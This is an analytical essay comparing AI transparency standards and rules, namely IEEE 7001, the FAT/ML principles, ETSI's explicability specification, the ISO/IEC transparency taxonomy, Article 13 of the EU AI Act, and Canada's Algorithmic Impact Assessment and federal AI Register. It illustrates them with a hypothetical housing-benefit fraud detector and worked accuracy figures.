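IEEE names its own *Ethically Aligned Design*, a series of reports to which more than 700 experts contributed, as the source of IEEE 7001. The documents don't show that the standard drew on the FAT/ML principles. One of the eight general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design* is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable", and IEEE set up the working group in direct response to a recommendation in that section. It approved the project 20 days after Diakopoulos and Friedler presented the five FAT/ML principles in MIT Technology Review. Winfield and Jirotka later listed ten sets of principles for robotics and AI published by the end of 2017, including the ACM's seven principles but not the FAT/ML five. The list came from an informal survey, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody in the working group had read the FAT/ML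 principles.

The two texts are closest on explainability, where IEEE 7001 is clearly more exact. Eastmere could arguably satisfy the FAT/ML principle without ever explaining a score, but it couldn't claim level 3 for users unless its investigators had a working "why" function to use.

On accuracy, the draft standard gives certifiers evidence of how the makers tested the system, while its levels for users cover how the system works. Winikoff and colleagues found that the standard's treatment of explainability left out how well the system works, so they added this to their own scheme. The FAT/ML Principles, by contrast, ask makers to check a sample of their data and publish the error rate.

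IEEE 7001 and the FAT/ML principles both provide for outside testing, but by different people. At the higher levels of IEEE 7001, certifiers can get source code and test materials. The FAT/ML principles would open the system to researchers and the public. A certifier probably sees more, but a researcher is freer to look for faults that neither the maker nor the certifier had thought of.

The levels cover responsibility and fairness least well. Lawyers may receive audit trails of a company's ethical governance, but Winfield and colleagues describe no level that gives an injured person somewhere to complain. They also describe none that requires error rates for different groups. A certifier might see what a learning system's training data contained and could spot a gap in it. IEEE deals with algorithmic bias elsewhere in the same series.

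IEEE 7001 is exact partly because of this narrower scope, since checking for a feature is easier than judging an outcome. The satirical mulching machine would score well on transparency to users, the public and accident investigators if it announced itself as a robot, logged its decisions and explained to each victim why it had chosen them.

IEEE 7001 is only a little clearer than the FAT/ML principles about who must act. Under its definition of transparency, the information comes from the system or its designers, so in Eastmere the vendor seems responsible for providing it. But the vendor can't explain why the council stops payments before anyone has looked at the claim. Winfield and colleagues list specifiers, designers, manufacturers, operators and maintainers as the standard's intended users, but do not divide the work among them in their article.

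### Use and revision since 2021

No published assessment of a real product under IEEE 7001 appears to exist. The nearest case is *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, which examines a real machine with a job much like that of nextVac's cleaner. It uses the risk assessment method of BS 8611 rather than IEEE 7001, although Winfield was a co-author. Companies may have assessed products under IEEE 7001 and kept the results private, which the compliance rule does not prevent.

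There are smaller signs of the standard's influence. Winikoff and colleagues took the idea of a scoresheet from it. Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a law firm's guide to the British government's AI principles, includes IEEE 7001 among the technical standards that companies should consider. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency, and the IEEE Standards Association describes IEEE 7001 as complementary to the programme. These examples don't show how any particular product scored.

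The 2021 text is still in force, and IEEE distributes it through a free-access programme. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, and the sector versions don't seem to have appeared. In April 2026, a separate IEEE group approved a first draft of a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI. IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody has revised it within ten years, so IEEE 7001 can stay unrevised until about the end of 2031. Its levels for users were set when robots that could answer "why did you just do that?" were still research projects.

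## The ETSI specification, the ISO taxonomy and the EU AI Act

A company that adopts IEEE 7001 can choose which levels of transparency its product will reach, but the EU's AI Act will soon make transparency a legal duty for makers of high-risk AI systems. The Act describes this duty broadly and leaves the details to technical standards, which are late. Two voluntary texts from 2025 address many of the same topics. ETSI, a European standards body, has specified what the documentation of an AI system should contain, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have published a shared vocabulary for describing such systems.

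### Five documentation elements

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), numbered TS 104 224, comes from a committee on AI security. It uses "explicability" for what most texts call explainability, and describes it roughly as the ability to show your working. In the specification, a transparent system is open to inspection and has no hidden parts. The term needed defining because computer scientists often use "transparent" to mean nearly the opposite: a process that runs without the user noticing it.

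The documentation should let a layperson follow the main data flows and processing steps. It has five elements.

| Element | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of system purpose | Mandatory | What the system is for and what part AI plays in it |
| Data sources | Mandatory | Where the data come from and how the makers verify the source |
| Purpose of each data source | Mandatory | What each source contributes, such as pictures of dogs for training |
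| Methods for judging data quality | Strongly recommended | How the makers check that the data are fair and accurate, and how they find and correct bias |
| Liable party | Mandatory | Who has to correct errors in each part of the system and maintain it |

The table makes every element mandatory except data quality, the one about bias. The specification is not quite consistent here, because the sentence introducing the table requires all five elements to be identifiable. But a vendor that left out data quality could cite the table and argue that it had complied.

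Naming a liable party is a clear improvement on the FAT/ML principles, which leave it unclear whether Eastmere's vendor or its council has to act. Under ETSI's approach, each part of the system would have its own liable party, perhaps the vendor for the model and the council for the score at which payments stop. A tenant would then know who has to correct a mistake, but not how to get her rent money back.

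The statement of purpose has to be unambiguous, complete, precise and well structured. ETSI explains that it should have only one possible interpretation, make sense without any other document, and use exact wording without confusing detail. "The system supports the efficient administration of housing benefit" would fail, since it could describe a calculator or a chatbot. Eastmere could instead write: "A machine-learning model scores each housing benefit claim from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. Investigators open a case on every claim above 70, and the council stops the tenant's payments."

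Even this version is ambiguous, because "fraud" could be read to include an honest mistake on a form. Probably no statement in ordinary language could meet the requirement literally. The requirement is still useful, because anyone who finds two reasonable readings of a statement has a specific reason to demand better wording.

The requirement also covers the system's purpose, which the FAT/ML guiding questions omit. ETSI gives the example of recruitment software that filters candidates by a personal characteristic instead of merit, which the documentation would reveal. But the purpose only has to be clear, not acceptable, so the mulching company could meet the requirement by stating its purpose clearly.

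ETSI's main example is a garden camera trained on pictures of cats, dogs, foxes and badgers to record which animals cross the lawn at night. A layperson can test it by leading a dog past the lens, or by checking that it doesn't mistake a deer for one of the four animals. Eastmere's tenants have no such easy test and would need something like the query interface in the FAT/ML auditability principle. ETSI doesn't require one.

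ETSI also doesn't require designers to publish the documentation, apart from the system's expected accuracy, and it doesn't change intellectual property protections. It does argue against secrecy as a defence, extending to AI the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The comparison doesn't fit Eastmere very well, because a fraud detector has nothing like a cipher's key, which the owner can keep secret and change at any time. A claimant who knows which answers lower the score can give them.

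### The event log

A fast system could make so many decisions that recording each in detail would overload it. ETSI therefore requires the documentation to identify which events the system logs, and each record must contain enough information to show what triggered the event. The record should also include the time, the clock used, the software versions, the hardware, and the data involved and their source. The documentation should name whoever must deal with the consequences.

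Suppose a tenant complains that Eastmere's software used the wrong income. A good log would show that version 3.2 of the model scored her claim at 14:02 on a certain day, using a figure from the tax office. Staff could then find out whether the mistake was in the tax office's file or the council's copy. Without the log, they might rerun the claim on a newer version, get a different score and never find the fault.

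The specification lets the designer choose which events to log. A vendor could log every crash and no scores, as long as it clearly documented this. ETSI's stated goal is to make the rationale for a decision clear, but the recommended fields mostly record the circumstances. IEEE 7001 goes further at level 4 for accident investigators, requiring the log to include the reasons.

### Metric precision and recall

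A designer has to publish the system's expected accuracy, naming both the measure and the level that the system should meet. ETSI recommends giving metric precision together with recall, the share of real positives that the system finds:

Metric precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In ETSI's worked example, a program looks for dogs in an image of twelve dogs and ten cats. It labels eight animals as dogs, of which five are dogs and three are cats. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. It misses seven dogs, so its recall is 5/12, or about 42%.

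Either figure can look perfect in a useless program. The table adds two invented programs that examine the same image.

| Program | Animals labelled as dogs | Real dogs among them | Metric precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's example | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 42% |
| Labels only the most obvious dog | 1 | 1 | 100% | 8% |
| Labels every animal as a dog | 22 | 12 | 55% | 100% |

A second ETSI example shows the same problem in a system that could plausibly be on sale. A face-recognition door admits 100 people with a metric precision of 98%, so two of them should not have got in. Of the 150 people it recognised, 120 had a right to enter, so its recall is 98/120, or 82%. A company could truthfully advertise only the 98%, without mentioning that the door wrongly kept out 22 people.

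Publishing both figures solves that problem but leaves others. Eastmere's software scored 80% on both measures, for younger and older tenants alike. The council could publish those figures for each age group without revealing that the software wrongly flags honest young tenants more often than honest older ones. Neither formula includes the true negatives, the honest tenants whom the software correctly left alone, so neither shows how likely an honest person is to be flagged.

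Metric precision also depends on how common fraud is. In Eastmere's test on suspected cases, 70 of 200 claims were fraudulent. If the software scored 10,000 ordinary claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and made errors at the same rates, it would find 160 frauds but also flag about 1,055 honest tenants. Metric precision would fall from 80% to about 13%, while recall would stay at 80%.

ETSI recommends measuring both figures on live data as well as on static test data, which would expose such a fall. Eastmere could measure metric precision with little extra work, since its investigators already examine every flagged claim. To measure recall, it would also have to investigate tenants with low scores. ETSI acknowledges that designers can measure either figure reliably only when they know the right answers.

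Despite these gaps, the specification is much more exact about accuracy than the FAT/ML principle. Makers following the principle identify and describe their sources of error but don't have to state how often the system is right, whereas ETSI has them commit to a figure that outsiders can compare with later results. Neither text sets a minimum, so the dog detector could comply with a figure of 42%. The FAT/ML document is stricter about errors in the data, because it calls for makers to publish an error rate, while ETSI only recommends that they document their methods.

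### From a report to a specification

Most of these ideas were already in a 2023 ETSI group report with the same title, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing*. It gave the views of the members who worked on it and contained only advice. The 2025 version turned much of that advice into requirements.

| Subject | 2023 report | 2025 specification |
|---|---|---|
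| Documentation elements | All five recommended | Four mandatory, one strongly recommended |
| Statement of purpose | Should be concise and precise | Has to be unambiguous, complete, precise and well structured |
| Event log | No list of contents | Documentation has to identify the logged events |
| Expected accuracy | Designer should be able to define it | Designer has to define and publish it |
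| Measure of accuracy | Documentation should name it | Documentation has to name it and give the level to be met |

The requirements bind only companies that claim to follow the specification or sign a contract that names it. ETSI also added templates with a row for each element, but a company could fill these in as vaguely as any model card.

The reference lists of both versions include the papers on model cards and datasheets. ETSI considers that model cards serve much of the same purpose as its own documentation of data sources. ETSI therefore drew on later work from the FAT/ML community, but neither list includes the FAT/ML principles, and nothing else in the two documents shows that ETSI used them.

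### The ISO/IEC taxonomy

ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, appeared in November 2025. It classifies "information elements", the pieces of information that somebody might want about an AI system, into groups. The standard describes what each element means and why different people might need it.

It has four levels. The right-hand column of the table gives invented entries for Eastmere's software.

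| Level | Some of the information elements | Possible entry for Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | Each investigator handles a third more cases than before |
| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, recommended and precluded uses, performance | Not for refusing a claim without an investigation |
| Model | Type of technology, features of the input data, algorithm, computational costs | Decision trees that use 40 facts about each claim |
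| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | 8,000 past investigations, all of people whom somebody already suspected |

A common vocabulary lets readers compare documents. Without one, one vendor might use "limitations" to mean technical weaknesses and another to mean forbidden uses. A council comparing their bids could then think that the second product had no weaknesses. The taxonomy has separate entries for "functional limitations" and "precluded uses".

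It also lets companies build on each other's documents. In an example from the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025), one organisation releases a general-purpose model and documents it. Another builds the model into a larger system, documents that system and refers readers to the original document for the model. The second organisation may leave out the original's recommended and precluded uses if it considers them irrelevant to its own system. This is sensible for uses the second organisation doesn't intend, but it also lets a careless company omit a warning.

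None of this requires anyone to disclose anything. The taxonomy defines what could go into a disclosure, just as a shared definition of saturated fat lets shoppers compare food labels, but something else, such as a law, has to make companies print the labels. Its elements are useful to consider "in at least some cases", and an organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each to decide how much transparency it needs. CEN-CENELEC also list reasons for leaving elements out. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may prevent a company from naming whoever funded a dataset, and publishing what data labellers earned could invade their privacy.

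These exceptions are reasonable, but the organisation that benefits from secrecy decides when they apply. A company could follow the taxonomy and publish only three elements. It could also use the taxonomy's precise vocabulary to describe very little, which might make its disclosure look more rigorous than it is.

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for most European standards, adopted the text unchanged. Their members, the national standards bodies, had until May 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. This requirement does not apply to companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Information technology* (2025), gives "None" under related directives or regulations, so adoption as a European standard does not appear to have given the text a role under the AI Act.

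ISO sells the 45-page *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) for 181 Swiss francs. The public previews omit the bibliography on page 43, so they don't show whether ISO and IEC cite the FAT/ML principles. The original proposal, which Britain's standards body, BSI, put out for comment in *Information technology*, lists Google's model cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes as comparable forms but does not mention FAT/ML.

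### Article 13 of the AI Act

The AI Act is a law, and its Article 13 covers transparency for high-risk systems. If Eastmere were in the EU, its software would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The vendor would be the "provider", which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the council would be the "deployer", which uses it.

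The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Legal theorists would call this a broad norm because people decide what it requires case by case, as with a duty to drive carefully, whereas a rule such as a speed limit fixes its requirements in advance. "Sufficiently" can cover both a medical scanner and a fraud detector, but a provider can't be sure beforehand how much transparency will be enough.

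The rest of Article 13 is more exact. The provider has to supply instructions that include, among other things:

- its name and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the expected level of accuracy, with the measures used, and any known circumstances that could affect it;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance.

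Other items are conditional. The provider has to describe how the system's output can be explained "where applicable", and give the system's performance for specific groups and information about the training data "when appropriate". Eastmere's vendor might decide that it was not appropriate to include performance by age, although a regulator could later disagree. ETSI's weakest wording also concerns bias, so neither text firmly requires the error rates for different groups that the FAT/ML fairness principle calls for.

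The four questions about precision give different answers for each text.

| Question | ETSI specification | ISO/IEC taxonomy | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Designers and implementers | Nobody | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What must they do? | Document five elements and the logged events; publish expected accuracy | Nothing; organisations choose from the elements | Make the system "sufficiently transparent" and supply instructions |
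| For whom? | Mainly laypeople | Stakeholders in many roles | Deployers |
| What evidence would settle it? | The documentation and the published accuracy | None | The instructions; for "sufficiently", the answer depends on future standards |

Article 13 is the only one of the three with legal force. Its instructions go to the council, and it does not require the vendor or the council to show them to a tenant. The FAT/ML Principles, by contrast, call for a document for the public. A separate part of the Act gives people a right to have certain high-risk decisions explained to them.

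### Harmonised standards

The EU often passes a law with general requirements and asks standards bodies to work out the technical detail in what are called harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

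The company can comply without following the standard, but then it has to argue for itself that the system is, for example, sufficiently transparent. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so the people who write it have a great deal of influence over what "sufficiently" means in practice, even though the standard is formally voluntary.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions on how to collect and interpret a system's logs "where relevant", and other parts of the Act require the logs themselves. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate headings for events that point to hazardous situations, events that suggest somebody has substantially modified the system, and events that help a deployer monitor it. It also covers how long to keep the logs and how to protect them. The ETSI specification lets the designer choose which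 events to log, while this draft would make the designer start from the purposes in the law. An annex links the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements.

The work is behind schedule. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had requested the standards in 2023 and expected them by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC would need until 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

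Related drafts were still out for comment in the summer of 2026. CEN's catalogue entry for the logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that it went to the national bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. The draft also depends on another unfinished standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists for publication in June 2027. The draft on human oversight was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

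No comment period for the transparency draft seems to have been announced. The draft is also hard for outsiders to follow because public listings number the parts of the series differently. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, on a site that tracks European standards work, lists transparency as Part 2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in Germany's project list, has accuracy and robustness as Part 2. As recently as March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Serbia's standards body, combined transparency and human oversight in Part 3. The drafters have apparently separated the two subjects since then. StandICT.eu's abstract lists terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency but gives no details, so providers still can't tell what "sufficiently" will mean in the standard.

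### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

High-risk rules for stand-alone systems such as Eastmere's were due to apply from 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready, so the EU changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

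The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 13 but postponed its application. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Eastmere's vendor has a delay of 16 months. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, points out that the new dates are fixed. If the transparency standard is still unfinished in December 2027, providers will have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means and defend their answer.

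The Omnibus also makes it easier to calculate some of the error rates that the FAT/ML fairness principle calls for, such as error rates by religion, which depend on personal data that the law restricts. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, so the council could calculate these error rates itself where strictly necessary. Article 13 would still not require anyone to tell the tenants the results.

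### Objections to governing transparency by standards

In *Stabilizing Translucencies* (2024), Charlotte Högberg argues that standards and transparency are in tension because standardising something makes it fixed, while what counts as transparent varies with the situation and AI systems keep changing. The standards she studied mostly treated transparency as a static, measurable transfer of information. She also warns that governments which rely on standards risk handing rule-making to undemocratic bodies, which may treat social values, and even human rights, like any other technical product.

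The way the AI Act standards came about strongly supports her concern about democracy. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes them. After a complaint about the committee's openness, the European Ombudsman considered the lack of public access to its agendas and minutes a significant issue, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The complainant had also questioned the range of experts on the committee. Drafts are confidential while work continues, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A tenants' group in Eastmere could lobby its member of parliament about the AI Act, but it would struggle to find out which experts were deciding what "sufficiently transparent" means.

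Pressure to finish could make this worse. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, and a tension between speed and technical quality. Giving six delayed drafts to a small group may well have been the fastest solution, but it left the work to fewer people.

Some participants come from outside industry. ETUC, a confederation of European trade unions, attended the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, and its newsletter is meant to widen access to the work. The complainant proposed openness rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. Such rules would address part of Högberg's objection without abandoning standards.

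Her point about static transparency applies less well to the newer texts. ETSI requires a company to update its documentation as it adds components, and the ISO/IEC taxonomy allows for systems that change after release and for stakeholders with different needs. But both still treat transparency mainly as information that passes from a maker to a reader. They give the reader no way to question the maker, which a relationship of accountability would require.

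The objection about values is harder to answer by reforming the committee. Experts are the right people to settle technical questions such as how to format a log, but whether a council has to reveal that honest young tenants are four times as likely as older ones to lose their payments is a political question. Article 13 leaves it open with the words "when appropriate", so the drafters of the standard may have to answer it or leave it to each provider. Parliament and the Council could have required disclosure of performance by group in the Act and left only the statistical method to the committee.

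## Canada's federal AI register

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, vendors give information to the organisation that uses their system, and the people being judged may never see it. Canada's federal government publishes information about its own systems in two ways. A 2019 directive requires departments to publish a scored assessment of software that helps them make decisions about people. This assessment is similar to the Social Impact Statement, but it is compulsory. In November 2025 the government also published the AI Register, a list of its AI systems. The government's guidance on the assessment credits consultations with public institutions, academics and civil society, and does not mention the FAT/ML principles.

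### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision, such as ending a benefit, that affects a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not cover systems still in testing. Before a covered system goes into use, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or a substitute named by the head of the department, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. This requirement identifies who must act much more precisely than the FAT/ML phrase "algorithm creators" does.

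The assessment is an online questionnaire, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points gets 15% taken off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level.

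The table shows the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the Directive.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A human | Head of the department |
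| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Staff training also increases, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV. At Level I, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must explain a refusal to the person concerned. At every level, it must tell people about any way to challenge a decision.

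Suppose a federal department used software like Eastmere's and scored 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, so the system would be at Level III and a human would have to make every final decision. If the department also earned 62 safeguard points, it could deduct 13.5 points from its risk score. The new score of 76.5 would be 45% of the maximum, which is Level II, and the software could stop payments without direct human involvement. The discount gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, and they need most of the available safeguard points to get it. But in this case it also removes the requirement for a human to make the final decision, which is itself a safeguard.

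Departments that don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because departments get no credit for something they can't confirm. But it can understate risks, because a department that had never checked whether its system created barriers for disabled people would score the same as one that had checked and found none.

An optimistic answer can also keep a system at Level I, where the department doesn't need an outside expert who might have challenged that answer. The Secretariat oversees compliance and departments may have to produce evidence on request, but the Directive doesn't require an independent check of every score.

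### A completed assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, the department may have to recalculate the benefit. It generates about 300,000 of these tasks a year, and had more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model sorts old tasks by whether the benefit should rise, fall or stay the same. The department can then close the "no change" cases and prioritize the others.

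The model scored 30 risk points on an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, including four for using personal information and four for drawing on several sources. Its effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances contributed only four points in total, because the department rated each as "little to no impact".

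The written reasons are less convincing than the scores. The department used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog in six answers, including those on why the effects on rights and dignity would be small. It also earned a safeguard point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to other systems, although it had already answered that the model would interface with other IT systems.

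The assessment does include an accuracy figure, which many model cards lack. The department puts the model's rate of accurately identifying "no change" claims at 90%, which could mean either metric precision or recall. If it is metric precision, about 10,000 of every 100,000 cases the department closed should have led to a higher or lower benefit. If it is recall, the model finds 90% of the real "no change" cases, and readers can't tell how many other cases the department closed by mistake.

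The department recognises that the worst case is that someone should have received more money. Its staff check random samples of the "no change" cases, and an officer will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But Level I does not require the department to tell claimants that software is involved, so they may not know they have anything to ask about.

### The register's fields

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the register on 28 November 2025, which listed over 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register includes early research and trials as well as working systems, but excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

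The first edition is a draft for public comment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Government of Canada AI Register (Minimum Viable Product)* (2025), officials assembled it from existing material, including impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. They warn that some entries are incomplete.

The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, counts 409 entries with 23 columns, which include English and French versions of the same fields. The fields cover:

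- the system's identifier, name, institution and description;
- its primary users, who developed it and any vendor;
- its status, capabilities and data sources;
- whether it uses personal information, and from which "personal information banks", the government's collections of personal records;
- whether users are told about the system;
- the results the institution expects.

One of the more consequential entries is for a name-search tool at the border. A fuzzy search finds near matches, so it can connect two spellings of the same name. The table combines details from Das and colleagues' study of the register, discussed next, and *Here are the 400+ ways Canada's government is currently using AI*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

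| Field | Canada Border Services Agency entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 |
| Description | Flags high-risk travellers and goods, and searches names across the agency's systems |
| Status | In use since 1994 |
| Data sources | Several datasets, which the tool indexes, scores and ranks |
| Personal information | Yes, from 28 banks, the most of any system on the register |

A traveller can learn from this that the agency may have searched for her name, but not what happens after a match, such as whether an officer can treat the match as a hint or has to question her.

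### The 2026 study of the register

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined every entry to find out what the government had chosen to describe. Dipto Das, Christelle Tessono, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Shion Guha, all at the University of Toronto, used a framework called ADMAPS, short for "algorithmic decision-making adapted for the public sector". It divides the subject into three parts, each with three elements:

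- algorithmic decision-making: the data, the kind of help the system gives and the uncertainty in its results;
- bureaucratic processes: resources, administration and training, and laws and policies;
- human discretion: professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb.

Das first labelled recurring patterns in the entries under these headings. The four researchers then refined the labels together and discussed their disagreements. They also treated missing information as evidence, such as when an entry for a mature system didn't mention uncertainty.

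An analysis of the register found that 86.3% of the systems were designed for government employees. Institutions had developed 43.3% themselves and bought 38.1% from vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. Only 21.4% used personal information, but another 24.4% of entries didn't specify data practices.

The 86% figure is the share of systems used by staff, so it doesn't show how many systems affect the public. Border officers use the name search, for example, but travellers suffer from its mistakes. Das and colleagues describe the 86% as "deployed internally for efficiency", which is too strong, because 44% of all systems were still in development. Even if that 44% included every system for the public, staff systems still in development would make up at least 30% of the entries.

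The main finding is that the entries often leave staff discretion unclear, as in the border entry, and rarely mention training, even for systems that support medical assessments or security screening and require staff to recognise bad results. Institutions may well train their staff, but readers can't tell from the register.

Entries treat uncertainty in three ways. Some describe a system as a pilot or experiment. Others make the system sound dependable. For example, one entry says that software verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but does not allow for poor images or new kinds of forgery. A third group does not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as summarising documents, where errors are likely.

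Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making". They call this "ontological design", meaning that the register's categories influence what people regard as AI and which decisions they think someone should answer for. If an entry describes only the technical abilities of a border search tool, readers may not think to ask about the officer who acts on a match.

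The evidence for the omissions is good, because anyone can check the entries. The claim about their effect on readers is more speculative, because the researchers didn't test how members of the public understood the entries. They studied only the register's text, and acknowledge that they couldn't see undocumented systems or how frontline staff work. Their coding required interpretation, and they didn't calculate how often independent coders would agree.

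Officials compiled the register from documents written for other purposes, so an entry may lack information about training only because the original parliamentary question didn't cover it. Some omissions may therefore be accidents of a first draft rather than signs of a considered view of AI, although readers lack the information in either case.

The study also found few completed impact assessments among the entries. It cites research on 303 automated government tools, of which only 4% had a publicly available assessment. That figure isn't a compliance rate, because the Directive doesn't cover tools in testing or tools that play no part in decisions about clients, such as an office translation program. Calculating compliance would require knowing which systems need an assessment, and the register has no field for that.

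Some systems may be missing from the register. Canada has over 200 federal departments and agencies, but only 42 institutions appear on it. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa and permit applications. Immigration officials may have omitted it or listed it under another name, and a person whose application went through Chinook can't tell which.

### The register and the FAT/ML principles

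The register gives only partial answers under the FAT/ML principles, while the Employment Insurance assessment adds some detail.

| FAT/ML principle | Register | Employment Insurance assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Names the institution, but no responsible person or route for complaints | Names the respondent and branch; confirms that people can challenge decisions, but not how |
| Explainability | Description, capabilities and data sources | Type of model and its three possible results; the system can't produce reasons for its decisions |
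| Accuracy | Expected results, but no error rate | The ambiguous 90% figure |
| Auditability | No access for outside testing | Audit trail of the system's decisions; records of tests for bias are not public |
| Fairness | No field | A process to test for bias, but no results |

A reader can therefore find the responsible institution, but not a person with the power to correct the system. The dataset's general contact address belongs to the Secretariat, which doesn't run most of the systems. The dataset has no field for redress, so a traveller whom the border tool mistook for someone else would have to look elsewhere for help.

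The register also doesn't show how often a system errs. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a member of the government's AI Strategy Task Force, told BetaKit that it was hard to judge whether departments followed good practice without more information about the systems' architecture, training data and testing. An institution can fill in "Expected results" with the time it hopes to save, without measuring the system's mistakes.

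### What the register makes possible

The register does better when judged against the government's own aims. At the launch, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promised information on "where and how AI is being used" and presented the register as a tool for planning and avoiding duplicate work. An official who wants a chatbot can find CANChat, which the broadcasting regulator built and several other departments have adopted or adapted. The official can learn whom to contact without knowing the system's error rate, though the rate would help in deciding whether to copy it.

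The register mainly helps the public by letting them know that a system exists, which Diakopoulos called "algorithmic presence". Outside researchers had already compiled a database of federal AI use, as CTV News reported in *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, but an official list is one the public can hold the government to. The register also makes it easier to notice that Chinook, which should perhaps be listed, is missing.

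The register is available as structured data under an open licence, so outsiders can analyse it as a whole or reuse it. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems, and Scott Hazlitt, a private individual in Manitoba, built a searchable website from the same data. Scassa points out that Ontario's ministries, by contrast, report their AI uses within the provincial government and have to tell the public only if people interact with a system directly or it helps make a decision about them.

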